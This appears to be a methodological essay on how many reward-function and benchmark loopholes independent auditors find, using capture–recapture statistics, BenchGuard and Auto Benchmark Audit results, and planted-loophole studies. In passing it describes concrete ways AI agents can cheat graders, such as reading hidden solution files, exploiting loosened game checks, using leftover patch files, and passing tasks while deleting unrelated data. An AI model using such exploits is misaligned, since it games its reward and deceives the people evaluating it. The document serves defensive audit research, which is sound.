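To test the assumption of independence, researchers need several lists of issues and a separate record of the issues that exist. Tu and colleagues' BenchGuard audit of BIXBench, the bioinformatics benchmark, nearly provides both. Experts had identified 24 issues in 50 tasks without using BenchGuard. The audit's five models found 8, 9, 11, 12 and 13 of these issues (33% to 54%), counting only exact matches.

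If the models were independent, the chance that all five miss an issue would be the product of their individual chances of missing it:

16/24 × 15/24 × 13/24 × 12/24 × 11/24 = 0.052.

At least one model should then have found 95% of the issues. The same kind of calculation predicts how many issues each number of models should find:

| Found by | Expected issues | Observed issues |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.2 | 4 |
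| Exactly one | 5.1 | 5 |
| Exactly two | 8.3 | 4 |
| Three or more | 9.4 | 11 |

Together, the models found 83% of the issues, fewer than predicted, but 46% were on the lists of at least three models, more than the predicted 39%. Differences in difficulty produce this pattern, because easy issues appear on most lists and hard ones on none.

Pairs of models also overlapped more than independence predicts. The five lists have 53 entries in total, 40 of which are for the 11 issues found by three or more models. Depending on how those 40 entries are divided among the 11 issues, the ten pairs of models have 58 to 61 shared issues, counting an issue once for each pair that found it. The expected number is 46. The typical Dice coefficient is about 0.56, compared with the models' average coverage of 44%. The overlap between a typical pair implies a total of 18 or 19 issues. The basic statistical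 model fitted to all five lists gives about 20.5, and Chao's bound gives 22.5, the closest of these estimates to the true total of 24.

Chao's bound may have succeeded partly by luck. The bound would have been 21.3 if one of the issues found by a single model had been found by two, and 24.8 if one of the issues found by two models had been found by only one. The observed counts also depend on which AI judge did the matching.

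The departure from independence may also be partly due to chance. Independent models with these success rates would miss four or more of 24 issues about 3% of the time. The real probability is probably somewhat higher, because the 24 issues come from only 17 tasks, and issues in the same task may be similar in difficulty. The excess of issues found by three or more models is too small to mean much by itself.

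A second audit of the same tasks gave a similar result. Tu and colleagues gave the models summaries of an agent's attempts at each task. Flash's recall rose from 46% to 67% and Opus's fell from 54% to 33%, but the five models together found 21 issues, only one more than in the first audit. If the models had missed issues independently, these recalls would give 96% coverage, but the observed coverage was 88%. This is weaker evidence than a new set of issues would provide, because issues that were hard to find in the first audit were probably still hard to find in the second.

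It is unclear whether the missed issues were inherently hard to find or the models shared a blind spot. All five used the same prompt, with instructions to leave out details that an agent could discover while working, such as file and column names. If the prompt led one model to discard a real issue, it may have led the others to discard it too. Testing people and models with different instructions would help separate these explanations.

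The experts' list wasn't complete either. In one task, the reference solution silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models reported this, but the experts had not. It is one of five possible defects that Tu and colleagues found outside the experts' revisions. If all five are real, the models' pooled list has 25 issues, 20 of them shared with the experts' 24, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 30. This estimate assumes that experts and models miss issues independently, which the dropped samples call into question. Tu and colleagues suggest that an expert may overlook such an omission because the scientific reason for it seems obvious.

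Of the 24 issues, 21 were instructions that left something out, such as whether to report a decimal or a percentage, three were errors in the reference answer, and none was an exploit. An analyst can find a missing instruction by comparing two texts she already has, but to find an exploit she has to imagine behaviour that nobody has written down. Some exploits are obvious and others take a long chain of reasoning to find, so exploits may well vary more in difficulty than missing instructions do. If they do, overlap will overstate the coverage of a loophole search by more than it did on BIXBench.

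## What low agreement shows about a method

When two analysts apply the same structured method to the same reward function and return different lists, a designer may decide that the method is no good. Her argument, written out in full, is:

1. A reliable method gives the same list whoever uses it.
2. Analysts who used this method gave different lists.
3. The method is therefore unreliable.
4. Nobody should trust the results of an unreliable method.
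5. Nobody should therefore trust the results of this one.

The first premise is a standard definition. Diemert and Weber define repeatability in hazard analysis in almost the same words. The second is usually true, since overlap between independent analysts is often below 50% in fields where it has been measured, although some of the disagreement may come from how their findings were matched. The third follows from the first two, provided that reliability is a matter of degree. If a single difference counted as failure, no method that relies on imagination would be reliable.

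When a method is unreliable, a designer who hires one analyst can't claim that the resulting list is complete or expect another analyst to reproduce it. A's list omits the possibility that the cleaning robot switches itself off, and B's omits the wedged bumper and the torn paper. An empty list is also weak evidence that a reward function has no loopholes. If an analyst has a 34% chance of finding each loophole, as the simplest model estimates for the hospital teams, a reward function with three loopholes will get a clean report 0.66³ of the time, or 29%.

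### Different lists can both be right

The fourth step is mistaken because it applies a rule for instruments that measure a single quantity. If two thermometers in the same bath read 20 and 30 degrees, at least one is wrong. But A can report the wedged bumper and B can leave it out without either being wrong. B contradicts A only if he considered the bumper and decided that the robot couldn't wedge it.

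Omissions also matter less once analysts pool their lists. BenchGuard's five models together found 20 of the BIXBench issues, while the best single model found 13. Pooling also makes the result more repeatable, so a method that is unreliable for one analyst can be fairly reliable for a team of five. Under the simplest model, two analysts who each find 34% of the loopholes have a Jaccard index of 20%. Two teams of five such analysts would each cover about 87.5%, and the index between their pooled lists would be 0.875 / (2 − 0.875), or 78%. The gain is smaller if half the loopholes are easy and half are hard, as in the earlier example. Agreement then rises from 37% between individuals to 70% between teams, and each team still covers only 67% of the loopholes.

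An audit's coverage of exploits matters more for repairing a reward function than agreement between auditors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated training against a faulty reward while an audit corrected for a fixed set of known exploits. The larger the share of exploits the audit covered at the start, the less often the trained system ended up using one. The paper concludes that such corrections are limited by the audit's coverage, the strength of the corrections and how accurately training applies them. It does not list agreement between auditors as a limit.

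A loophole that only one analyst found needs fixing as much as one that everybody found. Zeng and colleagues point out that blocking one exploit can leave others open, which they take as a reason to search the same task repeatedly.

### Are unmatched findings real?

Pooling is useful only if most of the findings that appear on only one list are real. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from AI benchmarks. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, has an AI agent inspect a task's files with shell commands and report each defect with its evidence, severity and a suggested repair.

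Wang, Bianchi and colleagues first compared the tool's findings with repairs that other people had made. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for command-line agents, had proposed changes to 22 tasks without seeing the tool's results. Four of the tasks needed only housekeeping, such as more memory. The researchers split the changes to the other 18 into 21 issues. The tool had found 14 of these exactly (67%), or 17 counting partial matches (81%).

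Ten of the 24 findings in this comparison had no exact counterpart among the repairs. The maintainers had not tried to list every defect, so counting all ten as mistakes, which gives a validity of 58%, could understate the tool's validity. The tool had also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers left alone, and the researchers checked the seven that had a major finding. Eight of the 11 findings on those seven tasks were strictly valid (72.7%), and one more was partly valid. One of the valid findings was that a task never specified how to prepare its images. The 95% interval for the strict figure is wide, roughly 39% to 94%, because there were only 11 findings.

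A larger review by human raters gave similar results:

| Findings reviewed | Number | Held up strictly | Held up at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, from 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, from the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, from SWE-bench Verified, with recorded runs | 25 | 92% | 96% |

An appendix gives the first number as 54, but no whole number of findings out of 54 rounds to 73%, so 56 is probably right. The review was internal, and reviewers may be inclined to accept a well-argued finding. They did reject some, including one about a task that told the agent to prefer official web pages as sources, although for one entry the grader accepted only a link to a private user's copy of a program. That finding looks reasonable, so a rejected finding isn't necessarily false.

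These figures may not carry over to loopholes, because most of the defects deny an agent credit for correct work. The tool missed the clearest loophole among the maintainers' 21 issues, where patch files left in a task's environment made cheating possible.

BenchGuard's results are less encouraging about unmatched findings. Its five models returned 383 findings on BIXBench, and 272 of them matched none of the experts' revisions, even partially. Tu and colleagues sorted all 272:

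| Kind of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring, with no harm shown | 112 |
| Dispute about a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the environment already supplies | 44 |
| Valid clarification that does not affect the score | 44 |
| Serious contradiction | 24 |

Fewer than one in ten of the unmatched findings were serious, and these came down to only five possible defects. In one, the question was about a jackdaw, but the reference answer fitted a zebra finch. Sorting out the false alarms took less than an hour. The share of unmatched findings that are useful depends on the auditor and on how strictly the reviewer defines a defect.

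A finding that only one analyst reports may simply be hard to spot, so skipping the sorting and keeping only shared findings can discard real issues. A majority vote among the five models would have kept 11 of the experts' issues and discarded nine others that at least one model had found exactly. Shared findings are still good candidates for early repair, because the serious defects were widely reported. Four models each contributed five of the 24 serious entries, and the fifth contributed four. If no model listed the same defect twice, four models reported all five defects and the fifth reported four.

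### When high agreement misleads

Similarly, a match between two analysts' lists is not enough reason to trust them. Suppose A and B both receive a checklist that asks what the robot would score by doing nothing. A now reports the shutdown as well, so he and B share four of six loopholes. Their agreement rises from 50% to 67%, but their combined list still has the same six loopholes. If the checklist had three questions and the analysts answered only those, they could agree perfectly and give the designer three loopholes instead of six.

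Auditors can also share a blind spot even when they use different tools. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) reviews earlier audits of grading programs and reports that none of them checked whether a successful agent had also changed data outside its task. Two of those audits could agree completely and still miss the flaw in a grader that passes an agent that books the right meeting but deletes another. The grader would repeat this error in every run of the task.

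The two hospital teams show that low agreement doesn't rule out a shared blind spot either. As one test of the teams' results, a researcher in Shebl and colleagues' 2012 study followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, attended consultants' rounds, watched nurses prepare and give the drugs, and spent two days in the laboratories. The main steps she saw matched those in both teams' flowcharts. The teams had understood the process, so a misunderstanding of it can't explain what they left out.

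The researchers then sent the results to the 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, all of them consultants. One named important failures that were missing from the lists, such as failing to check for allergies or to record the patient's age and weight. Three replies are too few to estimate how much was missing, but that consultant's reply shows that someone outside the teams could add to the lists.

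Incident reports gave the clearest result. Over three years, the hospitals' database recorded 52 incidents involving the two antibiotics, 22 of which met the study's criteria. The teams had listed the kinds of failure behind 13 of those 22 (59%). Both teams missed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The only other kind they missed was prescribing the wrong route of administration, which accounted for two incidents.

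The 59% is only coincidentally close to the 56% coverage that the overlap between the teams implies. The 59% counts incidents, and the nine that the teams failed to anticipate were of only two kinds. Staff report only the incidents they notice, so the database is also incomplete. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources of information beyond their own experience. For a reward function, those sources could include records of earlier training runs and published accounts of exploits.

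### Why a finding appears on only one list

A designer who knows only that agreement is low doesn't know what to change. There are at least five reasons why one analyst reports a loophole and another doesn't:

- **Miss:** the other analyst never thought of it.
- **Rejection:** he thought of it and decided that it wouldn't work.
- **Different reading of intent:** he agrees that the system could do it but believes the designer wouldn't mind.
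- **Different granularity:** he covered it in a broader or narrower entry, and the matcher did not connect the two.
- **False positive:** it isn't a real loophole, and he was right to leave it out.

The quickest way to tell them apart is to show each unmatched finding to the analysts who did not report it and ask why. Here is how this might go for the robot, with analyst C included because of her vague entry about the bumper (C2):

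| Finding | Shown to | Reply | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5: tears up paper | B | It never occurred to him | Miss |
| A2: wedges the bumper | B | He considered it, but thinks the arm can't reach that far | Rejection by B or false positive by A |
| B3: switches itself off | A | He assumed the designer wants an idle robot to save power | Different reading of intent |
| A2: wedges the bumper | C | She points to C2, that the bumper is a poor way to detect damage | Different granularity |

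The analysts should reply separately and in writing before they meet. In *Usability Inspections by Groups of Specialists* (Hertzum, Jacobsen and Molich, 2002), 11 specialists each inspected a website alone and then combined their findings in four groups. Any two specialists shared an average of only 9% of the problems they found, yet the specialists felt that they largely agreed. They treated their different observations as evidence of the same issues and became more confident in their own inspections. They may have been partly right, since two observations can have one cause, but a group that treats every difference as support will not discover what its members missed.

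Hindsight can distort written replies too. Once C has read about the wedged bumper, she may sincerely believe she meant it all along, so a claim of different granularity should count only if the original entry supports it under the written matching rule. Splitting the entries further and matching them again will show how much of the disagreement came from the way analysts wrote their entries. B's claim that he rejected the wedged bumper is more convincing if he noted the idea during his search, so analysts should keep a list of discarded ideas.

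Trying to carry out an exploit can settle a rejection or expose a false positive. If a simulated robot wedges its bumper and then collides without penalty, B was wrong to reject A2. A test run would also show whether the time penalty continues after a shutdown. If it does, B3 is a false positive whatever the designer wants. Rajan, who confirmed his exploits by running them, cites research in which an AI judge detected malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* likewise actually edited the data and recorded the changed state for each failure it confirmed. A successful exploit is close to proof, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence because a more skilful attacker might succeed.

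Running an exploit can't settle a dispute about intent. A and B may both watch the robot switch itself off and still disagree about whether that is a failure. Only the designer can decide, and she may never have considered the question. Something similar happened on BIXBench, where the experts changed a question to ask for a decimal proportion instead of a percentage. The grader already accepted both, and Tu and colleagues consider the change arguably unnecessary. Whether the original wording was a defect depends on what the question was supposed to test. When many disagreements are about intent, the best remedy is to state the task more clearly, because a better search method wouldn't resolve them.

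### Testing the method itself

Showing analysts each other's findings explains individual differences. To find out whether the method is responsible for them, researchers need further comparisons.

One way to find out why analysts disagree is to have the same analyst search twice. Suppose an analyst's two lists overlap by 45%, and lists from two different analysts overlap by 40%. Most of the disagreement then comes from which ideas happen to occur to someone on a given day, and repeating the search is an easy way to find more. If the analyst's own lists instead overlap by 90%, the analysts differ in some lasting way, and hiring a different one will add more than a repeat. People remember what they wrote, so researchers would need to wait for months or disguise the reward function before the second search. AI models are easier to test this way because a new session has no memory of the last.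 Rajan's three runs of one model overlapped by only about 72% in the tasks they flagged.

The repeat analysis has to use the same evidence. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran their auditor on several benchmarks both with and without records of agents' attempts. Without the records, the auditor flagged on average 53% of the major issues it found with them, ranging from 29% to 63% across benchmarks. Problems that arise during a task appeared only in the records, whereas ambiguous metadata and leaked tests were mainly visible in the task files. Two analysts who receive different materials may therefore disagree a great deal even if both use the method well.

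A method's agreement rate can also be compared with that of analysts who have no method. If analysts agree 20% of the time both when they use guide words and when they search freely for the same number of hours, the guide words aren't the cause of the disagreement. The guide words may still be worth using if they improve coverage. Diemert and Weber propose a similar trial for their version of STPA, with a control group that would use the original method. They treat effectiveness (whether a method finds the causes of hazards) separately from repeatability, and acknowledge that different analysts might get widely different results with their method.

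One small comparison used the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, for two procedures. Auto Benchmark Audit lets the model explore files over many steps, while BenchGuard puts everything into a single prompt. Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues exactly, and BenchGuard found 13. On ScienceAgentBench, both found ten of the 12 confirmed defects. A difference of two issues is too small to show that exploring files helps.

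### Planting known loopholes

None of these tests can reveal a loophole that every analyst missed. Researchers can check for such misses by planting loopholes and seeing which ones the analysts find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games to measure how often AI models cheat. Some games had the solution in a hidden file, and others had a bug in their source code. For example, a loosened check in Tower of Hanoi let the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, and Wordle filled out guesses that were too short with correct letters. A program around each game recorded any use of the planted loophole, so nobody had to judge whether the model had cheated.

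*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended this to 89 command-line tasks by adding a folder containing the solution and tests to each. Environments like these could provide the answer key for a study of agreement, though neither project asked analysts to list loopholes. Researchers would plant, say, ten loopholes, give the environment to several analysts without telling them the number, and count how many each analyst found and how many they found together.

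The planted loopholes should range from easy to hard, because a study that used only the easiest ones would report high agreement and high coverage for almost any method. In the games, the hidden solution has six levels of difficulty. At the lowest, the instructions reveal where the file is, and at the highest, the file is encrypted and the key is in another folder.

Planted loopholes work less well for testing analysts than agents because they can be too easy to spot. The command-line tasks, for example, have a folder called "admin" containing a note indicating that agents should not explore it. This fairly tests whether an agent will respect a boundary, but an analyst looking for loopholes would notice it at once.

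The score also covers only what the researchers planted. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni call their measurements "sound but not complete" because an agent can cheat in other ways that aren't recorded. An analyst who finds nine of ten planted loopholes may find a much smaller share of the natural ones. Roth and colleagues started from a version of the benchmark with 28 tasks revised after community review, to reduce the number of unknown flaws. Some flaws probably remain, so researchers should test any finding that isn't on the answer key before calling it a false positive.

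Planting several kinds of loophole also helps. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested four models on three benchmarks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 used the planted folder most often but cheated least often on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions. That result concerns models' willingness to cheat, but analysts could be just as uneven in what they notice.

### What to do about each result

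A designer who has an estimate of coverage from planted loopholes or past incidents can read the agreement figure alongside that estimate. In this table, coverage is the share of loopholes that appear on the pooled list, and the examples assume two analysts and ten planted loopholes.

| Agreement | Coverage | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Both find the same nine | Use one or two analysts for routine audits, and test them again with new kinds of planted loophole |
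| High | Low | Both find the same three | Bring in people or models with different expertise, change the checklist, and study records of past exploits; more analysts of the same kind will add little |
| Low | High | Each finds five, with one in common | Keep the method, always pool several lists, and never rely on one |
| Low | Low | Each finds two, with none in common | Find out why the lists differ, clarify the designer's intent and add analysts; replace the method if it does no better than a free search |
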